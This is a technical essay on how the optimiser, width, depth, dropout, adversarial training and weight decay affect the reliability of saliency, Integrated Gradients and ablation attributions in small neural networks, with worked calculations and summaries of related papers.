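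For ChaosMining, however, the linear bound is tiny. When n is large, it is about (d − 1)σ²/n, or a weight of about σ/√n on each irrelevant input if the error is spread evenly. With 8,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.01, that weight is about 0.001 (or ten times smaller if 0.01 is the standard deviation). The predictive input in the simplest formula has a slope of 1, so saliency would be nearly perfect. Rotation invariance correctly implies that more data, less label noise and fewer irrelevant inputs should help, but so does any account based on overfitting. If rotation invariance matters much in ChaosMining, it must be because the networks fit curved functions with far more weights than a linear model has.

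The bound also doesn't strictly apply to the default recipe, because Adam is not rotation invariant. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its first step moves both equally. If we rotate the coordinates by replacing the two weights with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the gradient becomes (2.83, 1.41). Adam again takes equal steps in these coordinates, but rotating them back gives a step proportional to (1.41, 0), so only the first weight moves. Gradient descent would still move the original weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

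*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) applies the same procedure to full networks, rotating the gradients, letting Adam compute a step, and rotating the step back. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 significantly worse after a random rotation of the parameters, so the choice of coordinates matters in practice. Adam treats inputs separately, but that doesn't mean it favours the predictive ones.

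### Width and weights that barely move

A very wide network can fit its data while each first-layer weight stays close to its random starting value, because each unit only has to contribute a little. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The starting weights are as large for irrelevant inputs as for predictive ones, so the trained weights are about as large for both too.

A rough calculation shows how wide a network has to be. Take one hidden layer of m ReLU units and the simplest ChaosMining target, a. PyTorch by default draws each weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the layer. The output weights therefore have an average size of 1/(2√m), and about half the units are active on a given case. If training moves only the first-layer weights on a, each by an amount δ in the helpful direction, the network's slope changes by

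(m/2) × 1/(2√m) × δ = √m·δ/4

The slope has to rise from about 0 to 1, so δ must be 4/√m. With 101 inputs, the first-layer weights start with an average size of 0.05.

| Width | Movement needed | Relative to starting size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.08 times |

At ChaosMining's default width of 100, the weights on *a* have to grow to several times their starting size. If the output weights move as much as the first-layer weights, the figure drops to about 0.1, which is still twice the starting size. So the default network is far from lazy, and doubling its width wouldn't make it lazy.

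The random sensitivity to noise inputs is also small. Before training, the slope with respect to each irrelevant input has a standard deviation of about 0.023 in this network, whatever its width. The largest of 100 such slopes would typically be about 0.06, so saliency would still rank input a first even if training left all of them unchanged. Training would remove much of this sensitivity, because many tiny changes across the units can cancel a slope without any one weight moving far. The 8,000 examples are plenty to determine 101 slopes but are less adequate for curved effects, because 101 inputs have 5,151 products of two inputs (counting squares) and 176,851 products of three. Some of the initial sensitivity could therefore survive in the curved effects.

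The greater drawback of lazy training is probably that the first layer can't select inputs. When the weights move a lot, those on predictive inputs can grow far larger than the rest, so the later layers receive mostly signal. A lazy network, whose weights stay close to their initial values, has to build its predictions from random mixtures of all the inputs.

These effects depend on how the network is parameterised, that is, on how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width. If the output weights start between −1/m and 1/m instead of between −1/√m and 1/√m, the width cancels out of the calculation, so the required movement is the same for every network. The initial slopes also shrink as the network gets wider. With learning rates scaled to match, a wide network would select inputs as freely as a narrow one and start out less sensitive to noise.

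The optimiser also matters because it affects how far each weight moves. Gradient descent takes small steps on weights with small gradients, but Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. ChaosMining uses a learning rate of 0.001, so fifty such steps would move a first-layer weight by about the average starting size of the weights in that layer. With 128 examples per step, fifty steps take less than one of the 1,000 epochs.

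The lazy regime could therefore explain ChaosMining's finding that width hurts, but it is an unlikely explanation at these widths. Shi and colleagues suggest that the networks memorise noise, which would change the weights on irrelevant inputs, whereas lazy training would leave them almost unchanged. Comparing the first-layer weights before and after training would distinguish the two explanations. The nearly equal weights in the Fashion MNIST experiment don't distinguish them, because either process could produce such weights.

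### Depth and noisy gradients

For depth, the best-known theory suggests the opposite of what the sweep found. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied randomly initialised ReLU networks with a single input and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient of the output at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one value to the next. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one value was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

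The cause is the way ReLUs switch on and off. A gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. After L layers, a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the paths is active for one input and 1/4ᴸ for both. The weights along different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is the ratio of these fractions:

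(1/4ᴸ) / (1/2ᴸ) = 1/2ᴸ

The correlation is 0.5 for one layer, 0.125 for three and about 0.00000006 for 24. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. If the network also uses suitable rescaling and batch normalisation (which standardises each unit's input across a batch of examples), the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

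If trained networks behaved like this, saliency should get worse with depth. Two nearly identical applicants could get unrelated saliency scores, and irrelevant inputs would often rank first by chance. Integrated Gradients and ablation should worsen less because they are less sensitive to errors in the slope. But in ChaosMining, deeper MLPs predicted better, and saliency kept the highest FPrec of the four methods.

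One likely reason is that the theorem describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. A network that has fitted a smooth formula such as a² on 8,000 examples must have a slope of roughly 2a, at least when averaged over short distances.

The assumption about active units may not hold either. Balduzzi and colleagues found that it holds on average with batch normalisation, which the ChaosMining recipe doesn't mention. Without batch normalisation, two inputs shared more and more active units as depth increased, and by layer 50 most units were always on or always off. Such a network is closer to linear, and its gradients vary less. The assumption also concerns typical pairs of inputs, but two very similar applicants will share most of their active units in a shallow network.

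FPrec can also stay high despite a fair amount of gradient noise. Suppose the predictive input has a slope of 1 and training adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every slope. The largest error among 100 irrelevant inputs would typically be about 0.54, so the predictive input would nearly always rank first. At a standard deviation of 0.4, the largest error would typically be about 1.08, and an irrelevant input would outrank the predictive one more often than not. Saliency could therefore look unaffected over a range of depths and then fail quickly.

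Gradient noise clearly did damage only at depths much greater than three layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, plain ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers they did worse than a linear model. An initialisation that made the network start out linear largely fixed this. The theory matters mainly for very deep networks without skip connections. Adding a layer or two to a small MLP probably improves its fit to the formula more than it roughens the gradient. To test this, one could extend the depth sweep to 20 or 50 plain layers and check whether saliency falls behind Integrated Gradients.

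### What dropout penalises

Dropout's effect can be worked out exactly for a linear model. Suppose the prediction is Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and at each training step we drop each input with probability p and divide the remaining ones by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. Each input is then multiplied by a random number with mean 1 and variance

(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² − 1 = p/(1 − p)

The expected squared error on an example is the squared error without dropout plus the variance that dropout adds to the prediction. The inputs are dropped independently, so their variances add up. Averaged over the data, training therefore minimises

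mean squared error + p/(1 − p) × Σⱼ wⱼ² × mean(xⱼ²)

In *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021), the same factor is 1/α − 1, where α is the probability of keeping an input. It is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2, 0.67 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5.

When the inputs are independent, dropout shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so it keeps their ranking and doesn't selectively remove irrelevant inputs. If an input's weight would be b without dropout, the best weight w with dropout rate p minimises (w − b)² + p/(1 − p) × w², multiplied by the input's mean square. The solution is w = (1 − p)b.

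For example, suppose all inputs have variance 1, and a linear model gives the predictive input its correct weight of 1 and each of 100 irrelevant inputs a weight of 0.05.

| Dropout rate | Predictive weight | Each irrelevant weight | Error on new data, beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.31 |

A little dropout improves the predictions because it shrinks 100 errors, although it also makes the network underestimate one real effect. But the predictive weight is always 20 times as large as the others, so saliency's FPrec doesn't change. In ChaosMining, dropout improved both the predictions and the FPrec of most methods, but this calculation explains only the improvement in predictions.

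Dropout can give weight to an irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one. Suppose default depends only on income, and postcode has a correlation of 0.8 with income. With enough data, ordinary regression gives income a weight of 1 and postcode a weight of 0. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives them weights of about 0.40 and 0.24, because it acts as a penalty on squared weights, which is smaller when the weight is split between the two inputs.

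Dropout scales the penalty on each squared weight by mean(xⱼ²), whereas ordinary weight decay penalises all squared weights equally. A flag for past bankruptcy that is 1 for 1% of applicants and 0 for the rest has a mean square of 0.01, so dropout penalises its weight very little. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) reports a similar effect in logistic regression, where dropout favours rare but useful features.

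Developers usually drop hidden units rather than inputs, and this changes what the penalty applies to. If we drop only the units in the last hidden layer, the same derivation holds with each unit's activation hᵣ in place of the input and its output weight aᵣ in place of wⱼ:

p/(1 − p) × Σᵣ aᵣ² × mean(hᵣ²)

The penalty is now larger when a contribution depends on a single unit than when many units share it. If one unit contributes c to the output, the penalty is proportional to c². If ten identical units contribute c/10 each, it is proportional to 10 × (c/10)², which is a tenth as much. This would favour predictive inputs if networks tend to learn real patterns in many units and accidental ones in few. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, because a network can also copy an accidental pattern across units.

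The effect of dropping units in earlier layers has no such simple formula, because the disturbance passes through the later nonlinear layers. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated two effects of dropout in deep networks. Dropout changes the average objective, as in the derivation above, and it adds randomness to each update, much as training on small batches does. They derived a regulariser for each effect and showed that the two can replace dropout in practice. Training the ChaosMining networks with one regulariser at a time would show which effect improves FPrec.

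### How Adam can put weight on useless inputs

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a dataset on which Adam and similar optimisers fit the training examples perfectly but learn almost nothing useful. The label y is 1 or −1, and the model is linear. Each example has three kinds of input:

- one predictive input, equal to y
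- two constant inputs, always equal to 1
- some one-off inputs, equal to 1 for that example and 0 for every other: one of them if y = 1, and five if y = −1

Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, and all weights start at zero. The first gradient has a size of 100 for the predictive input, because all 100 examples push its weight in the same direction. It has a size of 20 for each constant input, because the 40 negative examples cancel 40 of the 60 positive ones, and a size of 1 for each one-off input. Gradient descent moves the weights in these proportions. Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so in this first step it moves every weight by the same amount.

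Adam's weights stay equal in size throughout training. They end at −0.25 for one-off inputs that belong to negative examples and at 0.25 for all other inputs. The output is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 1 for a positive training example and 0.25 × (−1 + 2 − 5) = −1 for a negative one, so Adam fits the training examples perfectly. Gradient descent also fits them perfectly, but it finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which puts nearly all the weight on the predictive input.

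| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the predictive input | 0.966 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each constant input | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each one-off input, positive examples | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each one-off input, negative examples | −0.012 | −0.25 |
| Output for a new positive case | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Output for a new negative case | −0.94 | 0.25 |

New cases have none of the training examples' one-off inputs, so the Adam-trained model labels them all positive. Saliency also fails to single out the predictive input in this model, because that input ties with 262 others. In the model trained by gradient descent, the predictive input has the highest saliency, 75 times that of the next input.

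The example depends on having more weights than training examples, so that many solutions fit perfectly. A linear model with 8,000 examples and 101 inputs has a single best solution, which both optimisers reach if they train to convergence, but their weights can differ before then. Suppose the final weights are 1 for a predictive input and 0.02 for an irrelevant one. Gradient descent reaches 0.5 and 0.01 at the same time if the inputs are independent and have equal variance. Adam, with steps of about 0.001, brings both weights to about 0.02 after 20 steps, and the predictive weight becomes larger only after that. Warmuth and colleagues found this pattern in linear problems, where Adam and a related optimiser, Adagrad, learned the noise before the signal, so stopping early would favour gradient descent.

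Wilson and colleagues also found that plain stochastic gradient descent generalised better than adaptive methods in several deep learning tasks. Later theory is more mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small ReLU network on data with two predictive inputs. The first separates the classes roughly linearly. The second is near zero for one class and far from zero, in either direction, for the other. Gradient descent learned to use only the first input, while Adam without momentum learned to use both. Adam's decision rule was close to the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|, which has a lower error under the paper's conditions.

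Adam would find both predictive inputs, while gradient descent would find only one. In the reported experiments, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmark datasets in which a spurious feature was correlated with the label.

These seemingly contradictory results arise because Adam strengthens a network's response to inputs with small gradients, which helps if those inputs are predictive and hurts if they are noise. ChaosMining has both kinds of input. In the eight-feature formula, Adam might help a network learn the weak term g⁸/8 while also strengthening its response to 100 irrelevant inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues' theorems don't show which effect is larger, because they assume unlimited data and no irrelevant inputs.

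Batch size may determine how much noise a network fits when trained with Adam. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer convolutional network on data in which each example has one patch with the true feature and one that is mostly noise. They proved that Adam with large batches fits the noise and generalises badly, even with weight decay. Adam with small batches and suitable weight decay reaches a test error close to zero.

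The noise in this model is sparse, so each noise input is active in very few examples, like the one-off inputs above. With large batches, nearly every update includes those examples, and Adam turns their small gradient into a full-sized step each time. With small batches, most updates leave them out, and weight decay can shrink the noise input's weight between the updates that include them. Tang and colleagues also found that test error rose sharply with batch size for two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

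ChaosMining's irrelevant inputs differ in being nonzero in nearly every example, so small batches may protect its networks less than the theorem suggests. The default recipe also doesn't mention weight decay. A useful comparison of Adam with gradient descent on these tasks would tune each optimiser's learning rate, vary the batch size, and report FPrec separately for formulas with weak predictive features, where Adam's potential advantage is largest.

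## How dropout and optimiser interact in small networks

Combining an optimiser with dropout can have an effect that neither has alone. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small MLPs with seven optimisers, with and without dropout. They measured how strongly the hidden units responded to each of two features that the networks had learned equally well.

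### An easy feature and a hard one

A feature in this study is something the network has to compute from one or more inputs. The MLP takes binary inputs and has two outputs. One output is for the easy feature, which is the value of one input. The other is for the hard feature, which is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. Knowing any three of those four inputs doesn't help predict the answer, because the fourth can always flip it. The remaining inputs are irrelevant. The main text gives 32 inputs in total, but the appendix gives 64, with the easy feature copied into four of them in the main experiments.

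The networks had enough training data to get both features right on held-out cases. In one run, the hard feature took about 85 times as long as the easy one to reach 95% accuracy, but by the end each feature fully determined its own output.

To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represents a feature, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann fitted a linear regression that predicts every unit's activation from the feature's value. They then calculated the share of the layer's total variance that the regression explains. For example, suppose the easy feature e and the hard feature h each equal −1 or 1 equally often, and the layer has two units:

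u₁ = 3e, u₂ = h

The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance and the hard feature 10%. The output layer can still recover both perfectly, as u₁/3 and u₂. A feature's share of the variance is therefore different from its importance to the output.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the trained MLPs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Learning order accounts for part of this gap, since training on the hard feature first made it smaller. Another part arises because a network can compute whether a sum is odd in several ways, and the intermediate steps show up in the activations without matching the hard feature. The gap disappeared when Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs.

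The 5% still affects the network's outputs. Shifting the activations along the direction that encodes the hard feature flipped the outputs for that feature without changing those for the easy one. Flipping the outputs for the easy feature took a larger shift.

### Depth, width and other settings

The appendix compares MLPs with two, four and eight hidden layers and 32 to 512 units per layer. Deeper networks tended to have a larger gap between the easy and hard features, while width made little difference. Skip connections didn't change the pattern. Replacing the ReLU-like activation function with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, made the gap slightly smaller, and starting from smaller random weights made it somewhat larger.

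In ChaosMining, by contrast, wider networks did worse and deeper ones did better. The two sets of results are compatible. All the networks in the appendix's comparison generalised well, so extra width had little overfitting to worsen. The deeper networks there also computed both features correctly, so a larger gap doesn't mean that they predict or explain worse.

### Seven optimisers with dropout

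The optimisers were SGD (stochastic gradient descent), Adagrad, Adam, AdamW, RMSProp, Lion and Fromage. Without dropout, all seven behaved alike, and the easy feature dominated.

With dropout, the results differed between optimisers. Under SGD and Adagrad, the easy feature stayed ahead, although its lead was smaller at moderate dropout rates. Under Adam, the hard feature was slightly ahead at moderate rates. Under most of the other optimisers, the gap also vanished or reversed at moderate or high rates. The plots cover dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.25. SGD and Adagrad failed to learn at high rates and are missing from the plots for 0.25, so their comparison with Adam with dropout comes from the networks with a rate of 0.1.

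The reversal also appeared only at convergence. When the networks had reached 90–95% accuracy on the hard feature, the easy feature still dominated under every optimiser, so someone who stopped training then would have concluded that dropout and the optimiser hardly mattered.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann call the interaction surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation starts from their finding that units carrying the hard feature usually carry even more of the easy one. Suppose two units have activations

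u₁ = 3e + h, u₂ = 3e

The network can compute h as u₁ − u₂, which cancels the easy feature. If dropout switches off u₂, only 3e + h is left, and its sign depends entirely on e. A network trained with dropout would therefore benefit from reducing the easy feature's activity in the units it uses for the hard one.

Once the network gets nearly everything right, both that benefit and the gradients are small. SGD's steps shrink along with the gradients. Adagrad's do too, because it divides each gradient by a total built up from all the earlier, larger ones. The other five optimisers keep taking sizeable steps. Adam, AdamW and RMSProp divide by recent gradients only, Lion uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, and Fromage ties the size of each step to the size of the layer's weights. These five could therefore finish a late reorganisation that SGD and Adagrad barely begin. This conjecture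 would explain both the split between the optimisers and the timing. If it is right, training the SGD networks for much longer, or with a higher learning rate, should shrink their gap too.

The reversal may be specific to small networks on simple tasks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also trained transformers to report eight features of a string of letters. With dropout on and test accuracy above 99%, the transformers were biased towards roughly the same features as without dropout. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann expect ordinary training, which uses complex tasks and usually stops before full convergence, to resemble the earlier stage of the MLP runs, when the easy feature still dominated. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) accordingly describe the biases as generally persisting across optimisers and dropout. This description fits most of the results but omits an exception, Adam with dropout.

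### What a sweep from one default misses

The table shows which feature explained more of the hidden variance in the MLPs at convergence.

| | No dropout | Moderate dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Easy, by a lot | Easy, by less |
| Adam | Easy, by a lot | Hard, by a little |

The easy feature leads with SGD and no dropout, but not with Adam and dropout together. A developer who starts from SGD without dropout and changes one setting at a time would miss this. Switching to Adam alone barely changes the easy feature's lead, and adding dropout alone reduces it without eliminating it, so the developer would naturally expect the easy feature to lead in the untested combination too.

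A developer who starts from Adam without dropout makes the opposite mistake. They find that the optimiser doesn't matter and that dropout puts the hard feature ahead, so they expect the same from SGD with dropout. Both developers measure three cells correctly but wrongly assume that dropout has the same effect with both optimisers.

ChaosMining's default was to train with Adam for 1,000 epochs, without dropout. Its finding that dropout improved attributions therefore applies to long training with Adam. It might also hold for SGD or when training stops early, but the sweep gives no evidence either way.

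Interactions can be much larger than this one. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 3,124 inputs. Only 80 of these carried information about the label, while 320 encoded relations unrelated to the label and 2,724 were noise. On the hardest half of the cases, networks trained with SGD with momentum, Adam or Muon were all about 50% accurate, no better than chance. Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update has about the same size in every direction.

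Zhang and Liu then froze some first-layer weights at their random starting values, so the network still received the irrelevant inputs but could not adjust those weights in response.

| Frozen weights | Accuracy on the hardest cases, across the three optimisers |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9–50.4% |
| Those on the 320 unrelated inputs | 50.1–50.4% |
| Those on the 2,724 noise inputs | 49.7–50.5% |
| Both groups | 68.5–70.6% |

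Freezing both groups raised accuracy by 18 to 20 percentage points, but testing each group separately would have suggested that neither mattered. Replacing the irrelevant inputs with zeros after ordinary training didn't help, so the damage happened during training.

In a second task, the label depended on one of three pairs of inputs, and the rarest pair mattered in only 10% of cases. On those cases, Muon reached 67.6% accuracy and SGD with momentum reached 55.6%. Zhang and Liu then froze the weights on the noise inputs, keeping the rule and the frequency of each pair the same, and Muon reached 84.4% and SGD 84.9%. They chose the learning rate separately for each condition, so a badly suited learning rate is unlikely to explain why the gap closed. A comparison of optimisers on data with many noise inputs may therefore not carry over to cleaner data. These experiments measured accuracy, so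 they don't show whether attributions would change in the same way.

Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical, but testing pairs takes far fewer training runs. With one alternative value for each of ChaosMining's eight factors, a developer needs 37 recipes: the default, eight single changes and 28 pairs of changes. Across all formulas and seeds, that means training 2,775 networks, about twice as many as in the one-at-a-time design with three values per factor. The extra recipes would reveal an interaction like the one between Adam and dropout, but not one that needs three changes at once. Saving each network at several points during training also lets the developer test the effect of stopping time without more training runs.

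### From hidden activity to input attributions

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann measured hidden activity, so any effect on the scores of individual inputs is an inference. The two-unit example shows that hidden activity can change without changing those scores. If we change the units from 3e and h to e and 3h, and adjust the output weights to match, the hard feature's share of the variance rises from 10% to 90%. The network's output for every input stays the same, as do its saliency, Integrated Gradients and ablation scores. DeepLIFT scores also stay the same, because the changes in activations and output weights cancel out.

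*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that this separation is general in two-layer linear networks, where networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. Neither good generalisation nor robustness to input noise forces a network to adopt a particular representation, but robustness to weight noise does restrict the representation. Switching off a hidden unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout may restrict representations in a similar way. That would fit dropout's effect on the MLPs' hidden activity without implying that the inputs' influence on the output had changed.

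The optimiser and dropout can change attributions only if they alter more than the scale of the activations. The definitions of the methods suggest that DeepLIFT would be the most affected, because its scores can change when a network computes the same answer in a different way. A network can compute the hard feature in several ways, so that feature's scores are the most likely to vary.

Saliency is exposed because training on zeros and ones leaves the function's slope almost unconstrained. For example, take a single input a and two networks:

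F₁(a) = a
F₂(a) = ReLU(2a − 0.5) − ReLU(2a − 1.5)

Both networks output 0 at a = 0 and 1 at a = 1, so testing on valid inputs cannot distinguish them. At a = 1, the saliency score is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, because the second network's output is flat there. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1 for both. With several interacting inputs, the outputs at the baseline and the input still determine the total attribution, but its division among the inputs can depend on the network's behaviour at intermediate values that never occur in the data. Ablation with a baseline of zero is probably the least affected, since it compares the outputs for two valid inputs.

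Hidden activity can also affect attributions indirectly, when a developer builds a second model on top of the first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained classifiers on the MLPs' hidden activations to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were only weakly predictive, but strongly preferred the easy one when both were highly predictive. In the latter case, a faithful attribution for the combined model should give more credit to the easy feature's input. The preference might be weaker or reversed if the original MLPs had been trained using Adam with dropout, which would be simple to check.

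Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested how the optimiser affects a network's reliance on two predictive features. They lit one extra pixel in each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that also identified the digit. A small convolutional network could therefore use the digit's shape, the pixel or both. To find out which it used, they tested it on images where the shape and the pixel indicated different digits. At the end of training on the same data, the network trained with SGD more often predicted the digit indicated by the shape, while the one trained with Muon more often predicted the digit indicated by the pixel.

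Here too, the results depended on when training stopped and on the data. Networks trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for much longer than those trained with Muon, which began to use the pixel earlier. SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel was faint, but Muon's peak was higher when it was bright. A faithful attribution method should therefore rank different inputs highest depending on the optimiser, the pixel's brightness and when training stopped. Dragutinović and colleagues measured reliance through accuracy and did not compute attributions. Running saliency, Integrated Gradients and ablation on the same networks would show how well each method tracks the change in reliance, because the conflicting images already show which feature each network relies on more.

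## Adversarial training, weight decay and the attributions of small networks

Adversarial training and weight decay both limit how much a network's output changes when its inputs change slightly. Adversarial training can change which inputs saliency ranks first, while the evidence on weight decay is mostly about how much attribution scores change when the input is perturbed.

In adversarial training, each step first changes the training examples, within a limit ε, in the way that raises the network's error most. It then updates the weights on the changed examples. Training therefore minimises the average of

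max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

The limit ε can apply to each input separately or to the overall length of the change δ. A network is robust if its predictions withstand such changes.

### A signal that changes position

People who look at saliency scores usually assume that the inputs with the largest gradients mattered most in that particular case. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption on data where the relevant input differs from case to case, unlike in ChaosMining, where the same features are predictive in every case.

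Each example in their simplest dataset has d inputs and a label y, which is 1 or −1. One of the first d/2 inputs, chosen at random, contains y. The other inputs, including all of the last d/2, contain only noise of size at most η.

Shah and colleagues' theorem concerns an infinitely wide MLP with one hidden layer of ReLUs and both layers trained by gradient descent. If training converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes its least confident correct output as large as possible for a given total size of the weights. They proved that if η is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every example, has the same nonzero size at each of the first d/2 positions and is zero at the rest.

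Saliency then shows which positions can carry the label, but not which one carries it in this example. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because features that matter in other examples leak into the explanation of this one. The theorem doesn't rule out other max-margin classifiers that have no leakage, but MLPs with 10,000 hidden units behaved as it predicts. With ten inputs and no noise, they classified every test example correctly and had equal gradients at all five relevant positions. After adversarial training with perturbations limited to 0.35 per input, the same architecture highlighted only the position that contained the label.

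The table shows why, for an example with y = 1 in the third position. The formulas omit constant factors, and the first holds when the sum is between −1 and 1.

| Training | Output | Saliency at positions 1–5 | Output before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, −0.75 |
| Adversarial | Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)] | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0.75 |

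Standard training favours the sum because a hidden unit that reads all five positions helps with every example, while a unit that reads one position helps with only a fifth of them. For the same total weight size, the network whose units read all five positions outputs 0.204 on this example, and the network whose units each read one position outputs 0.032.

An attacker who can shift each input by 0.35 lowers the third input to 0.65 and the other four to −0.35. The sum becomes −0.75, so the first network gets the label wrong. In the second network, inputs smaller than 1/3 in size contribute nothing, and the four inputs at −0.35 are just outside that range, so they contribute only −0.05 each. The output is (3 × 0.65 − 1) − 4 × (3 × 0.35 − 1) = 0.75, which has the right sign. The flat range that protects the network also makes the gradient zero at the four empty positions.

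The second formula comes from a conjecture by Shah and colleagues about adversarial training with ε close to 0.5. Its constants can't be exactly right for such ε, because with five positions this network misclassifies attacked examples once ε exceeds 0.4. Widening the flat range to ε would fix this, and the third position would still be the only one with nonzero saliency.

Whether adversarial training improves the score depends on which positions count as correct. It clearly helps if the target is the one position that carries the label in this case. But if all five relevant positions count as predictive features, FPrec would fall from 1 to about 0.56, because the four empty relevant positions now tie with the five noise positions at zero. Averaging the attributions over many cases before computing FPrec would bring it back to 1.

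### Feature leakage in images

Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in half the images.

Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost no predicted labels. But saliency highlighted both the pattern and the digit in the standard networks (an MLP and a ResNet-18), and only the digit in the adversarially trained ones. When Shah and colleagues put the digit on top in every image, the leakage disappeared from the standard networks too, which supports their explanation. They also found that gradients before and after training were uncorrelated on four standard image datasets, so traces of the random initial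 weights are unlikely to cause poor saliency there.

In the five-position example, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation with a baseline of zero don't leak, because the empty inputs already equal the baseline. In BlockMNIST they did leak, as did three other methods, probably because the second block isn't empty. Removing its lines changes pixels where a digit could have been, which can change the output score without changing the label. If so, ablation correctly measures a weak response to the lines, but this doesn't show that the lines decided the label.

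Nobody knows which pixels are the right ones in ordinary images, so Shah and colleagues trained some new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and others on images that kept only the lowest-ranked. If the saliency rankings are right, the first group should be more accurate. With 20% of the pixels kept, the first group's accuracy minus the second's was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for three standard convolutional networks, and about 15 points after adversarial training. For standard ResNets on two datasets, training on the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels.

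MLPs gave less uniform results. On photographs of house numbers, saliency from standard MLPs ranked pixels better than chance, but adversarial training increased the difference by roughly 10 to 30 points when 10% of the pixels were kept. On Fashion MNIST, standard MLPs did no better than a random ranking. The test assumes that the new networks learn to use the same features as the original. The choice of pixels also depends on the original network's prediction and may reveal the label, so a large difference doesn't prove that the original network used those pixels.

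Robust models can still show leakage. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) measured leakage on BlockMNIST and found that adversarial training with a one-step attack suppressed it only to a limited extent. The paper's method, which penalises reliance on features that small perturbations can disrupt, reduced leakage considerably more.

### From smaller weights to steadier scores

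Weight decay acts on how much attributions can change between two nearly identical inputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analysed this for methods that remove inputs, including feature ablation and Shapley values. Their argument starts from the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

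A layer with weight matrix W can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, and a ReLU can't stretch it further. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a network with K layers, this gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_K‖_F

Weight decay shrinks the squared weights, which lowers the bound. If it makes every weight in a network with four weight matrices 10% smaller, the bound falls by about 34%, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.656.

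The step from L to the attributions is short. If the input changes from x to x′, each of the two outputs that ablation compares changes by at most L‖x − x′‖, so an ablation score changes by at most twice that. Combining the d scores into one distance gives

‖scores(x) − scores(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

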